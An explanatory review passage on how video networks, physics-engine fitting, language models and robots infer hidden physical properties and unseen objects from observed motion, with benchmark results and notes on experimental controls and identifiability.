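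They also had to prevent a simple rule such as "bouncy objects hit the target" from working. In one elasticity scenario, an object bounces along a platform towards a mat on the far side of a wall. In some videos the wall is low, and only a bouncy object clears it. In others it is tall with a slot at the bottom, and only an object that stays low gets through.

Another control removes the opening part of the video, so the network cannot infer the property. If a network normally uses the opening, its score should fall. The table gives overall accuracy in 2023 for four of the seven networks. The last column shows their scores when the video ran long enough to show the outcome.

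| Percentage of videos correct | Full video | Opening removed | Outcome shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCVD, predicts pixels | 54.3 | 54.3 | 59.9 |
| ALOE, represents objects | 53.4 | 52.5 | 55.5 |
| SlotFormer, represents objects | 56.7 | 56.2 | 65.1 |
| DPI-Net, receives exact 3D positions | 60.2 | 57.5 | 92.2 |

Random guessing scores 50%. None of the six networks that worked from video gained more than 1.3 points from the opening, and with 768 test videos a difference that small could easily be chance. Tung and colleagues reasonably conclude that the networks were not inferring the properties. But the last column shows that the video networks usually got no more than 65% of the answers right even when the video showed whether the objects touched. A network that can't reliably detect a collision shown in the video would fail this test even if it had inferred the mass perfectly.

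DPI-Net appears to be an exception on mass, where it scored 75.9% with the true value and 60.1% without it. According to the appendix, the researchers gave it the true property values, so its mass score shows only that it could use a mass it was given, although the main text suggests that it may have learned to infer mass. The true friction and elasticity values didn't help it at all, so its difficulty with those properties was in prediction.

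In a further experiment, reported in the published *Appendix*, Tung, Ding and colleagues trained four networks to estimate the property explicitly as well as predict contact. The networks' contact scores changed by between −1.2 and +1.3 points. The researchers infer that the networks had no access to the property, rather than having access and failing to use it. Contact scores alone don't show this, because a network might estimate friction well and still predict contact poorly. The accuracy of the estimates would have been a more direct test.

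People found the task hard too. Two hundred participants each watched 32 videos without feedback and averaged about 60%. SlotFormer's accuracy was only about three points lower, although the paper describes a huge gap between people and machines. People and SlotFormer differed more clearly in which videos they got right. Across videos, the answers of one half of the participants correlated at 0.37 with those of the other half, while SlotFormer's correlated with people's at only 0.12. The networks did worse than people on videos people found easy and better on videos people found hard, but random guessing would produce the same pattern.

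The difference has persisted in newer networks. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) compared video networks with people on the original *Physion*, which doesn't require inferring hidden properties. The networks were as accurate as people but used different strategies.

### Fitting a physics engine to the video

Another way to estimate a hidden property from motion is to simulate the scene with many candidate values and keep those that reproduce the video. This is the computer version of the mental simulation that Hamrick and colleagues attribute to people. An early example is Galileo, which Wu, Yildirim and colleagues introduced in 2015. It used a 3D physics engine inside a probabilistic model to infer objects' mass, friction and shape from videos. The engine supplies the laws of motion, so such a system only has to find the values.

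Searching for the values of hidden properties can take many simulations. *LLMPhy* (Cherian, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do this search. In its TraySim test, a pusher strikes a tray of bottles, wine glasses and martini glasses. Objects of the same type have the same sliding friction, stiffness, damping and inertia, all of which are hidden from the system. The system is shown one such collision, then an image of the same types of object in a new arrangement, and must predict which will stay upright when the pusher strikes at a different speed.

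The language model writes a short program containing its estimates, and the simulator runs it. The language model then receives the difference between the simulated and observed paths and revises the program, up to 30 times. Because the program names each quantity, the language model can use physics knowledge to revise it, for example by lowering the friction if a glass slid but its simulated copy fell. In a second phase, a model that also accepts images reconstructs the new arrangement in the same way. The simulator then runs the new collision to get the answer.

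With the true arrangement supplied, LLMPhy scored between 77.3% and 79.8% on TraySim's 100 problems, depending on the language model. Choosing property values at random scored 50.8%, and CMA-ES, a standard search method with no built-in knowledge of physics, scored 75.8%. GPT-4o, answering from the images without a simulator, scored 32.1%, and six people averaged 54.2%.

When LLMPhy also had to reconstruct the arrangement, its best score was 66.3%, against 59.7% for CMA-ES, but it used GPT-4.1 for the reconstruction while the CMA-ES version used the weaker GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, LLMPhy scored 62.0%. The errors in the estimated properties were also similar. LLMPhy's average error was smaller for sliding friction (0.30 against 0.35) but larger for damping (2.87 against 2.67). So the language model's knowledge of physics seems to help a little, but most of the benefit comes from having a simulator.

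A second data set, CLEVRER-LLMPhy, has 35 problems about which spheres and cubes will collide. When the methods were given the true arrangement, LLMPhy's answers overlapped with the correct ones by 97.2% on average, compared with 91.7% for Bayesian optimisation, another standard search method, and 85.2% for CMA-ES.

LLMPhy gets a lot of help in these simulated tests. In the first phase it gets the objects' exact 3D paths from the simulator instead of extracting them from video. It also has an example program and access to the same engine that produced the scene. Real-TraySim uses real scenes, which no engine matches exactly. A robot hand pushes a tray of boxes, and the researchers estimated the paths from video and supplied approximate shapes for the objects. The true mass of a box was about 18 grams. Two versions of LLMPhy estimated 8.7 and 12.0 grams, CMA-ES 0.76 and Bayesian optimisation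 49.1. Cherian and colleagues acknowledge that many combinations of properties would produce the same motion, and suggest that the language model's prior knowledge led it to more plausible values. If so, part of the estimate came from knowing what small boxes usually weigh, and the method might do worse on a box with a lead weight inside.

In *∆YNAMICS*, Kao, Huynh and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the search by training a model to write the simulator's settings directly. They fine-tuned a small vision-language model, which takes images and text, on 400,000 simulated one-second videos paired with the settings that produced them. To remove shortcuts based on appearance, they replaced the ordinary frames with *optical flow*, a map of how each part of the image is moving, without its colour or texture. The average error for sliding friction was 0.16 with either kind of input, so the model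 didn't need appearance to estimate friction. For damping, the average error was slightly lower with ordinary frames (1.52) than with optical flow (1.72), perhaps because the checkerboard floor helped the model judge movement.

General models, given three examples each, did worse than the trained model on friction. Claude 4 Sonnet's average error was 0.43, Qwen2.5-VL's was 0.66 and InternVL3's was 0.81. On damping, Claude's average error of 1.71 was about the same as the trained model's. Kao and colleagues counted these errors only in scenes where a model had identified the right set of objects. Claude did so 45% of the time, and the trained model, using optical flow, did so 97% of the time. The averages therefore cover different sets of scenes, and the true gap may be larger or smaller.

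### Scores of current models in 2025 and 2026

Some hidden properties can be found with a short calculation from an object's motion. If a ball dropped from one metre bounces back to 64 centimetres, its elasticity is the square root of 0.64, or 0.8. Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, used such calculations as a benchmark for elasticity, viscosity and friction. To control for shortcuts, they varied drop height, viewpoint, object appearance and lighting independently of elasticity, and made similar changes for the other properties. They also tested on real videos and on simulated ones with unfamiliar lighting and viewpoints. Methods built on these calculations did best, followed by networks trained on video. Multimodal language models did worst, though they improved when the prompt explained the measurement step by step. A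 language model may therefore fail on such a video partly because it doesn't identify what to measure.

In a related test, *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) gave multimodal models example collisions, some of which broke real physical laws, and then asked about a new one. The models struggled to learn the rule from the examples. The law-breaking collisions serve as a control because a model can often answer questions about ordinary collisions from its training, without using the examples. *PhysicsLENS* (2026) states a hidden property in words and checks whether a video generator produces the corresponding motion, so it tests whether the model can use a property without requiring it to infer that property.

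The most informative recent scores on Physion++ come from *PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026), which tested current models on 384 Physion++ videos, all with rigid objects. The paper's own system, also called PhysMind, reconstructs the scene in 3D, tracks the objects and fits friction, bounciness and mass ratios to their paths, using equations of motion that the researchers supplied. It fits mass ratios because collisions don't determine individual masses. If two objects have never touched, directly or through others, the system relies instead on what such objects usually weigh and on the values for similar-looking ones, so appearance becomes a clue again.

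| System, August 2026 | Percentage of videos correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 49.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash without the video | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 51.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.1 |
| PhysMind, using Gemini-3-Flash | 59.6 |

Most of the models did no better than guessing. PhysMind's lead over GPT-5.5 was six videos, too few to show that it is better. PhysMind led GPT-5.5 by 19 points on the counterfactual questions in CLEVRER, a test about colliding objects with no hidden differences in mass or charge. So an explicit simulation helped much more when the system didn't have to infer a hidden property first. Newer models may do better.

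GPT-5.5's score was modest but clearly above chance. The model may have inferred the properties from the opening of the video, or it may have used the objects' first movements in the new scene, which can also depend on friction or mass. Removing the opening, as Tung and colleagues did in 2023, would help to show which it used.

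## Recovering objects that never appear in the data

In the video tests, every object was in view and only its properties were hidden. Researchers have also removed whole objects from simulated scenes and trained networks on the movement of the rest. These networks receive exact positions and velocities instead of video, so they don't have to detect or track the visible objects. Much of this work builds on a method for scenes where all the objects are visible but the forces between them are unknown.

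### Neural relational inference

*Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues, 2018) simulates five particles moving in a box. In one set of simulations, each pair of particles had a 50% chance of being joined by an invisible spring. In another, the particles carried positive or negative charges, so every pair either attracted or repelled each other. The paper's method, NRI, is given only the particles' paths and has to learn which pairs interact and how the interactions affect their motion.

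1. An *encoder* network reads 49 time steps of all five paths. For each pair of particles, it outputs a probability for each type of link, such as 0.9 for "spring" and 0.1 for "no spring". (The types have no names during training, and the network has to find a use for them.)
2. The program draws a type for each pair from these probabilities, which gives a complete graph of links.
3. A *decoder* network takes the graph and the particles' current positions and velocities. It calculates the effect of each link, adds up the effects on each particle, and predicts how that particle's position and velocity will change.
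4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the loss

Σ(true state − predicted state)²/2σ² − Σ*H*

The first term is the prediction error, scaled by a fixed variance σ². *H* is the entropy of the encoder's probabilities for a pair, which is highest when the encoder is least certain. Subtracting *H* penalizes confident guesses, so a confident guess is worthwhile only if it reduces the first term by more than the penalty.

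Over one short time step, a particle moves in almost a straight line whatever forces act on it, so a decoder could ignore the links with little loss of accuracy. Kipf and colleagues therefore made the decoder predict ten steps in a row from its own output, so that the errors from ignoring the links build up. They also gave it a separate small network for each type of link.

NRI classified 99.9% of pairs correctly in the spring simulations, the same as an encoder trained on the true links. For charged particles it classified 82.1% correctly, compared with 95.0% for the encoder trained on the true links and about 50% for guessing. Yet its forecasts for charged particles were nearly as good as those of a decoder given the true links, with an average squared error 6% higher ten steps ahead and 24% higher after twenty. Kipf and colleagues explain that distant particles hardly affect each other,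 so getting a link between them wrong adds little error to the forecast.

NRI makes some mistakes because it classifies each pair separately. If A attracts both B and C, then B and C have the same charge and must repel each other, but nothing in the encoder's output enforces this. *Neural Relational Inference with Fast Modular Meta-learning* (Alet, Weng and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2019) searched for all the links together and classified 88.4% of charged pairs correctly.

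### How a missing object creates false links

NRI assumes that the visible particles are the only ones. Suppose that balls A and B aren't connected, but each has a spring to an unseen ball U. Every ball has a mass of 1, and each spring pulls with a force of *k* times its length. If *a*, *b* and *u* are the balls' positions, the accelerations of A and B are

*a*″ = *k*(*u* − *a*) and *b*″ = *k*(*u* − *b*)

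Subtracting the first equation from the second removes *u*:

(*b* − *a*)″ = −*k*(*b* − *a*)

The gap between A and B therefore changes exactly as if a spring of strength *k*/2 joined them directly. A network that cannot represent U can reduce its prediction error by inferring a link between A and B.

The visible motion contains a clue that this link is false. A direct spring would pull A and B equally hard in opposite directions, so the point midway between them would move at a constant velocity until one hit a wall. U's pull instead makes that point accelerate.

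*Amortized Causal Discovery* (Löwe, Madras and colleagues, 2020) explains how unseen causes can mislead methods like NRI, which treat one object as acting on another if its past helps predict the other's future. When an unseen cause drives two objects, the past of each can help predict the other's future even though neither affects the other. Gong and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy by giving NRI only the five visible balls in larger spring systems. It classified 89.7% of the links among them correctly when one ball was hidden, but only 68.8% when five were. For charged particles, the figure fell from 71.4% to 59.0%.

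### Giving the network a place for the missing object

Löwe and colleagues hid one ball out of five and added a network that outputs a path for it. The encoder uses this path and the visible ones to infer which balls are linked, and the decoder uses it to predict what happens next. The design assumes that exactly one ball is missing. Training doesn't use that ball's true path, the true links or the law of the springs. The springs in these simulations act in one direction, so one ball can pull another without being pulled back.

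Estimating the missing ball's path helped the network. It classified 91.8% of links correctly, compared with 88.2% for a network that ignored the missing ball, and its forecasts for the visible balls had 37% less error. But the estimated path was hardly more accurate than placing the missing ball at the average position of the visible ones. Its squared error was 0.0375, compared with 0.0397 for the average position.

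The contrast was much larger in a second experiment, where the hidden ball pulled all four visible balls and none of them pulled it.

| Treatment of the hidden ball | Links correct | Forecast error, visible balls | Error in hidden path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 76.0% | 0.0431 | – |
| Placed at the average visible position | 78.2% | 0.0365 | 0.0357 |
| Path inferred, true path never used | 99.4% | 0.0251 | 0.137 |
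| Path inferred, trained on true path | 99.3% | 0.0240 | 0.0006 |

The networks in the last two rows infer links and forecast the visible balls almost equally well. But the one that never trained on the true hidden path has over 200 times as much error as the other in estimating that path, and does worse than the simple average.

A likely reason is that the network that outputs the hidden path is trained together with the decoder that reads it. If the network halves every distance and the decoder doubles it, the forecasts stay the same. The video networks that Wang and colleagues studied could distort their scale of position in a similar way. Löwe and colleagues found that their network underestimated the hidden ball's motion in the first experiment, which fits this explanation.

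Giving the decoder the true law removes this freedom. Löwe and colleagues did this for a hidden "temperature" that multiplied every spring force. When the temperature could be 1, 2 or 4, the estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the true values. When it could be 4, 8 or 16, the correlation was 0.66, and the network chose the right value only 35% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Stronger forces make the motion more chaotic and harder to predict.

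Alet and colleagues instead limited the paths that the missing ball could take. They first trained a model on complete scenes with the true links, so the decoder learned how real balls move. Their program then searched only for the missing ball's starting position and velocity, and the learned dynamics determined the rest of its path. It adjusted these starting values to bring the predicted paths of the visible balls closer to the observed ones. It also kept trying very different starting values, because a small change at the start can make a large difference later. Alet and colleagues cite the example of Neptune, which astronomers found in a similar way.

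When one of five spring-connected balls was hidden, the squared error in its estimated state was 0.0011, compared with an error of 0.0076 from predicting that visible balls will stay where they are for ten steps. Visible motion can therefore be enough to locate a hidden ball, at least when only one is hidden and the dynamics are known.

### Training on the missing paths

Gong and colleagues' system, SIHA, alternates between rebuilding the missing balls' paths and inferring the links. It trains on complete paths and is given the number of balls that will be missing, but not the links or the force law. A robotics team might have such training data if it could track all its robots in the laboratory but lost contact with some in the field.

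1. One network turns the visible paths into a path for each missing ball. The missing balls are interchangeable, so training first matches each output to a true path in whichever way gives the least total error.
2. An NRI network, already trained on complete scenes, infers the links among all the balls from the visible and rebuilt paths.
3. Another network rebuilds the missing paths using these links. Most of its attention mechanism gives less weight to pairs that seem unconnected, but one part ignores the links altogether. Without that part, the error in the hidden paths was four times as large in a test with three hidden balls.
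4. NRI infers the links again from the new paths. At test time, the program goes through steps 3 and 4 five times.

The table shows the percentage of links that each method classified correctly in spring systems with five visible balls. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Hidden balls | NRI on visible balls only | SIHA: visible to visible | SIHA: visible to hidden | SIHA: hidden to hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
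| 1 | 89.7 | 99.7 | 98.4 | – |
| 2 | 76.1 | 98.9 | 95.8 | 79.0 |
| 3 | 72.9 | 97.2 | 88.6 | 67.4 |
| 4 | 70.3 | 96.0 | 81.7 | 60.5 |
| 5 | 68.8 | 93.1 | 75.9 | 57.0 |

When some balls were hidden, SIHA recovered most of the lost accuracy on links between visible balls, but when several were hidden, it learned little about the links between the hidden ones. It did worse on charged particles. With five hidden, it classified 66.6% of the links between visible particles correctly, and its accuracy on links involving hidden particles was close to chance.

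Alternating between steps 1 and 2 contributes less than the training data does. With five hidden balls on springs, a single pass through both steps gives 93.0% accuracy on visible links, compared with 93.1% for the full procedure. Repeated passes help more with links that involve hidden balls, especially when two or three balls are hidden. With two hidden balls, accuracy rises from 68.1% to 79.0% on the link between them, and from 91.4% to 95.8% on links between visible and hidden balls.

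Gong and colleagues also tried training the first network without the true hidden paths, judging it only by how well NRI then forecast the visible balls. With one hidden ball, this version still classified 98.2% of the visible links correctly, but its error in the hidden path was about 170 times as large as when it was trained with the true paths. The error was nearly as large when the researchers used an NRI network trained on complete scenes and kept it fixed, so a private code shared by the two networks can't fully explain it. The forecasts for the visible balls were also poor, with about ten times the error of plain NRI, which ignored the hidden ball, so training had failed to find a path that explained the motion well. Gong and colleagues point out that other ways of training without the hidden paths might work.

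Another test of SIHA used recordings of people walking, with all seven joints of the left arm removed. SIHA forecast one walker's visible joints with an error of 0.0078, compared with 0.0125 for NRI when it also lacked the arm data. But people's arms swing in a regular rhythm with their legs, so a network trained on complete recordings can use that pattern to fill in a missing arm. The test therefore provides little evidence that SIHA can infer a hidden object from the forces it exerts.

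### When the number of missing objects is unknown

Hoang, Jo and Periwal (2019), in *Data-driven inference of hidden nodes in networks*, explain why the visible data can't settle how many objects are missing without some further assumption. Every hidden object added to a model gives it more freedom, so its fit to the visible objects keeps improving. They studied networks of 100 units that switch between two states, rather than moving objects, and alternated between inferring the connections and the states of the hidden units. To choose the number of hidden units, they minimised

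*D* = *D*ᵥ(1 + *N*ₕ/*N*ᵥ)

Here *D*ᵥ is the error on the visible units, and *N*ₕ and *N*ᵥ are the numbers of hidden and visible units. With 60 visible units, a model with 40 hidden ones beats a model with none only if it cuts the error by more than 40%. In simulations with 10, 20, 30 and 40 hidden units, this rule gave the correct number.

Gong and colleagues ran versions of their system built for zero to five hidden objects and chose the version that best predicted the motion of the visible ones. For springs, this gave the right number of hidden objects at least 83% of the time, and 99.9% of the time when none were missing. For charged particles, accuracy fell from 92.3% with none missing to 45.5% with five. Because zero is one of the options, the procedure can detect a hidden object without prior information that one exists, although the researchers built in the possibility of missing objects.

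SIHA is less accurate when it has too few slots for the missing objects. In a spring system with five balls missing, it classified 77.1% of the visible links correctly with two slots and 93.1% with five.

### Good forecasts without the hidden object

*STEMFold* (Kumawat, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) aims to forecast only the visible objects. It doesn't require the number of hidden objects and is never trained on their paths. It combines observations of the visible objects at different times into a probability distribution over a latent state, advances that state in time with a learned equation, and predicts the visible objects' future positions from it.

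In the hardest test, 25 of 30 objects were hidden. When predicting the spring system 30 steps ahead, STEMFold had a squared error of 0.0097, less than half that of the best alternative, a version of NRI with links that can change over time. For charged particles, its error was 0.0094, compared with 0.0114 for a simple network that predicted each object from its own past. That difference is small relative to the reported spread of about 0.007 in each error. The main version of STEMFold also seems to have received the links among the visible objects. In a separate comparison on springs with the same number hidden, removing that information raised its error by about 70%.

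STEMFold doesn't output a position for any hidden object, and Kumawat and colleagues leave that to future work. They note that different arrangements of hidden objects can produce the same visible motion. Springs give an exact example. Suppose two unseen balls, at positions *u*₁ and *u*₂, each have a spring of strength *k* to every visible ball. Their combined pull on a visible ball at *b* is

*k*(*u*₁ − *b*) + *k*(*u*₂ − *b*) = 2*k*(*ū* − *b*)

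where *ū* is the average of *u*₁ and *u*₂. A single ball at *ū* with springs twice as strong would pull equally hard. If it also had twice the mass, it would respond to the visible balls just as the average position of the pair does, so the match would last until one of the hidden balls hit a wall. A network that represented one heavy ball at position 2 could forecast perfectly when the truth was two balls at 1 and 3, with nothing at 2. The visible motion also couldn't show whether a spring joined the two hidden balls, because it would pull them equally in opposite directions and leave their average unchanged. This may be one reason why SIHA did so poorly on links between hidden balls.

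Inferring the links more accurately doesn't guarantee a better forecast. With five charged particles hidden, SIHA classified more of the visible links correctly than plain NRI (66.6% against 59.0%), but its forecasts for the visible particles had slightly more error (0.0036 against 0.0033). To check whether a network has located a hidden object, researchers need to compare its estimate with the true position, or ask for a forecast that depends on that position, such as what would happen if someone took away the ball at 1.

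### Learning masses from planetary motion

Planetary data provide a test outside these simulated boxes, although the objects are all visible and only their masses are hidden. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 30 years of positions for 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. A NASA service calculated these positions from orbital models fitted to observations, so they are cleaner than raw telescope measurements.

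The network has one adjustable number for each body. For every pair, it takes the two numbers and the displacement between the bodies and outputs a force. The program applies that force to one body and the opposite force to the other, adds up the forces on each body, and divides by the body's number to get its acceleration. This builds in Newton's second and third laws, so each number plays the role of a mass. The researchers fixed the Sun's number at 1 because the motion determines only relative masses. They didn't build in how gravity depends on mass or distance.

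After training, the estimated masses were off by 9.1% on average. A second program then searched for a simple formula that matched the network's forces and found Newton's law of gravity, in which the force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network with this formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. Small errors in the network's version of the law had distorted the earlier estimates.

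The largest errors in Lemos and colleagues' results were for bodies that have little effect on the others. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so its orbit can be used to infer the masses of the bodies that pull on it but not its own. Neptune's mass can be inferred from the orbit of its large moon Triton, but Mercury and Venus have no moons. A network can therefore have a poor estimate of Venus's mass and still predict the other planets' motion well. A better network could not have fixed this, because the recorded motion contains little information about these masses. The path of a spacecraft sent past Venus would provide the missing information about its mass.

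## Choosing experiments and knowing when to stop

Mercury pulls so weakly on the other planets that its mass is hard to infer from their orbits. Astronomers can send a spacecraft, but an agent at the table can more easily launch another test particle to produce motion that depends on the quantity it wants to know. It then has to decide which experiment to run next and when to stop and answer. The studies with movable discs showed that people benefit from choosing their own experiments. Trained networks and robots can benefit too, although a robot may handle a changed load correctly without ever estimating its mass. Language models, however, often answer before they have enough evidence.

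### Expected information gain

The *entropy* of a belief measures how uncertain the agent is. In bits, it is

*H*(*b*) = −Σ *b*(*s*) log₂ *b*(*s*)

It is zero when the agent is certain and highest when every state is equally probable. With the three inverse-square sources at 1/3 each, it is 1.58 bits. The information gain of an experiment is the amount by which it lowers the entropy. The agent can't know this amount beforehand, because it depends on the reading, so it averages over the readings it might get:

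EIG(*a*) = *H*(*b*) − Σ *P*(*o* | *a*, *b*) *H*(*b*′)

The sum runs over every possible observation *o*, and *b*′ is the agent's belief after seeing *o*. For continuous readings, the sum becomes an integral. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) calls this average the *expected information gain*, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) credits it to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

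The table shows the formula's results for three places where the agent could release its next test particle. The instrument's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, as before.

| Release position | Acceleration if the source is at 1, 2 or 3 | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | 0.01, 0.03 or 0.06 | 0.03 bits |
| −1 | 0.25, 0.44 or 0.56 | 0.68 bits |
| 0.5 | 4, 1.78 or 1.44 | 1.47 bits |

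At −9, the noise is much larger than the differences between the predictions, so a reading would provide almost no information. At 0.5, even the two closest predictions are more than three standard deviations apart, so one reading would almost settle the question. The actual gain can differ a lot from the average. For example, the reading of 0.40 at −1 yielded only 0.22 bits because it fell between two of the predictions.

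A particle at 0.5 would also distinguish the 1/*d* source at 0.8 from the source at 2, which a particle at −1 cannot do. The first source would give it an acceleration of 2.67 and the second 1.78. But the formula includes this benefit only if the agent has already put the 1/*d* source on its list.

Always choosing the most informative next step can also work poorly over several steps. A robot may have to cross the room before it can weigh a box, but walking tells it nothing about the box, so a robot that considers only the next step may never go.

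### When the property is only a means to something else

Some agents earn their reward by naming the hidden property. Others need to know it only to reach another goal, so an experiment is worthwhile for them only if its result could change what they do.

Take the agent that earns 1 point for rolling its ball through position 1 but loses 10 if the source is there. If each of the three positions has a probability of 1/3, rolling would lose it 2.7 points on average, so it does nothing and scores zero. A test particle at 0.5 would show with near certainty whether the source is at 1. Two times in three it isn't, and the agent can then roll and earn its point, so the test is worth about 0.67 points. Finding out whether the source is at 2 or 3 would reduce the entropy further but wouldn't raise this agent's score, so failing to learn this is not a sign of poor reasoning.

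### Learning to poke blocks

*Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Denil, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) showed early on that networks can learn to experiment. In a task called Which is Heavier, four blocks of equal size can move up and down, and their masses change at random from one episode to the next. At each step the agent either pushes one block with a fixed force or names the heaviest, which ends the episode. It gets a positive reward for a right answer, a negative one for a wrong answer or for giving none within 100 steps, and no reward for the pushes themselves. The agent is a recurrent network that sees either the blocks' heights or an image of the scene, and it isn't told that mass exists or that force causes acceleration.

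Each step before answering reduces the eventual reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, a right answer after ten steps is worth 60% of an immediate one, compared with 90% at 0.99.

Denil and colleagues varied how much the blocks differed in mass. In the easiest version, the block picked to be heavy had an average mass of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the others averaged 0.09. Agents trained on this version learned to push blocks until one responded like a heavy one, then name it immediately. In the hardest version the averages were 0.75 and 0.25, so a block that seemed heavy might not be the heaviest, and agents usually made at least four pushes before answering. When the penalty for waiting was smaller, individual agents also tended to take longer in episodes where the two heaviest blocks were close in mass, as an experimenter who knew the structure of the problem would.

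To test whether the choice of pushes mattered, the researchers replaced each of a trained agent's pushes with a random one, but still let the agent decide when to answer and what answer to give. Episodes stayed about the same length, but accuracy fell in every condition. Part of the drop may have occurred because the network had learned to interpret its own sequences of pushes, and random ones were unfamiliar to it. Even with their own pushes, agents made mistakes, especially in the harder versions, where the two heaviest blocks sometimes had almost the same mass.

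In the second task, Towers, invisible bonds join some of the blocks in a stack of five, and the agent knocks the stack over to find out how many separate pieces it contains. Agents solved this almost perfectly. Denil and colleagues then slowed the simulation from the agent's point of view, so that a collapse took up to ten times as many steps. A trained agent still waited about the same amount of simulated time and remained accurate. It had therefore learned to wait until it could see the answer from the fallen blocks, rather than just count steps.

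These agents learned a procedure for checking mass when appearance didn't indicate it. But training had already fixed the question and the possible answers, and one push was enough to get useful evidence about a block. Neither task required an agent to work out which property mattered or what kind of experiment would reveal it.

### Robots that estimate a load by moving

A walking robot doesn't need to report how heavy its load is, but it will fall if it doesn't adjust its movements to the weight. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot to adjust to hidden loads and slippery ground in two stages, both in simulation.

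1. A control network learns to walk by reinforcement learning. It is given 17 facts about the situation: the mass and position of the load (three numbers), the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder, trained at the same time, compresses these into eight numbers that the control network uses.
2. A second network learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of the robot's joint positions, tilt, foot contacts and commands. This is possible because the joints don't move exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the load and the ground.

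The real robot has no access to the 17 facts, so the second network supplies the eight numbers ten times a second. The 12-kilogram robot could carry loads up to its own weight with a high success rate. With plastic over its feet, it also crossed an oily sheet in 90% of attempts. In one recorded crossing, two of the eight numbers changed when its feet began to slip and stayed changed after it recovered its gait.

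Kumar and colleagues compared several versions in simulation, under conditions that changed during each walk.

| What the control network uses | Successful walks |
|---|---|
| True values of the hidden facts | 76.2% |
| Estimate of the eight numbers (RMA) | 73.5% |
| No information, but trained to tolerate variation | 62.4% |
| Estimate of the 17 physical facts | 56.5% |

They argue that the eight numbers don't need to be correct, as long as they lead to the right action. This avoids some of the identifiability problems described earlier. If a heavier load and weaker motors made the legs sag in the same way and needed the same correction, the robot would not have to tell them apart. The comparison is weaker evidence against estimating physical quantities in general, because 12 of the 17 facts were individual motor strengths, which may be hard to infer and matter little.

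Later systems have estimated physical quantities successfully. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) lists several that output payload mass or friction. In *SplitAdapter* (2026), a simulated humanoid lifted boxes of 0.5 to 4 kilograms, and its estimate of each box's mass then approached the true value. In *Adaptive-MHE* (2026), a legged robot pushed a 3-kilogram basket. When somebody added another kilogram halfway through, the robot re-estimated the mass from the basket's response and pushed harder.

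Such adaptation can also improve forecasts. *ε-WM* (2026) updates a world model of a robot as its load, friction or motor strength changes. In one example, friction in a robot arm's joints fell by 62% shortly before the forecast began. After 40 steps, the predicted arm was on average 6.5 centimetres from the true one, compared with 23.7 centimetres for an earlier method, ReBAL.

A robot can also respond correctly to a hidden mass without estimating it. The humanoid in *Ctrl-F* (2026) handles objects whose mass changes partway through, and its control network receives neither mass nor force as input. For boxes that it pushes or drags, it commands 2 to 4 newtons more for each added kilogram, which is about what friction requires. A version trained only on masses that stayed fixed within each episode adapted just as well. Both versions track the object and push harder when it lags behind its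 intended path, much as a thermostat heats a cold room without estimating the room's insulation. A correct response is therefore poor evidence that a robot has inferred the mass, unless the task requires it to act before an error appears.

*Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (Kajitsuka, Murooka and Kanehiro, 2026) studied tasks that can't be done by reacting only to the current view. In one, a simulated robot must lift a bar and hold it level, but the bar's centre of mass may be off to one side. The first lift is both an attempt at the task and an experiment. If the bar tilts, the robot has to put it down and grasp it elsewhere. Once the bar is back on the table, it looks the same as before, so the robot must remember which way it tilted.

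The system learned from human demonstrations. It represents the hidden property as a single number, predicts what the robot will observe next, and adjusts the number to reduce the error. With centres of mass that had appeared in the demonstrations, two versions of the system succeeded in 97% and 92% of trials, compared with 86% for an ordinary imitation network that sees only the last 0.2 seconds. With new centres of mass, the two versions succeeded in 30% and 32.5% of trials, and the ordinary network in 22%. An imitation network that saw the last 1.5 seconds succeeded in only 7% of trials with new centres of mass, so a longer record of observations did not make up for the lack of an estimate of the property.

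A wrong estimate could lead to mistakes. In another task, a real robot had to put a soft pouch with a weight in it into a frame. It succeeded in 18 of 27 trials when it estimated the weight's position, against 11 with the ordinary network. But the estimate sometimes stayed near the middle after the pouch had visibly tilted, and the robot then tried to push the tilted pouch into the frame. It never did this with the ordinary network, which made no such estimate.

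### Buying measurements

Language models face a different version of the problem because they can plan experiments in words and analyse the results with code. In *MAD Physics* (Jain, Bennani and colleagues, 2026), the models can choose what to measure but cannot push anything. In the classical-mechanics part, several balls attract one another and bounce around a box. The prompt gives their masses, sizes and starting velocities, so the model must infer the law of motion, which the researchers may have altered. For example, gravity may be inversely proportional to distance instead of distance squared.

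The model has a budget of 200 units and chooses which balls to observe, when, and how precisely. A measurement uses 2, 5 or 10 units, with noise of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 respectively. Repeating 2-unit measurements to reduce noise is inefficient, because averaging 100 of them would use the whole budget to reach a noise of 0.01, which a single 5-unit measurement provides. They make sense only for covering more balls or more moments, when the differences the model needs to detect are large.

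When the budget runs out, the model predicts where the balls will be at later times. Jain and colleagues tested four Gemini models in late 2025 and measured the typical error as a fraction of the box's diagonal. The lowest error under normal gravity was 0.29, by Gemini 3 Flash, and no model did better under any altered law. If a ball is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, always guessing the centre also gives an error of 0.29, so these scores show no clear ability to predict the motion. They also don't show that the models chose their measurements badly, because small errors grow quickly when balls attract and hit one another, and even a model with the right law might fail to predict positions so far ahead.

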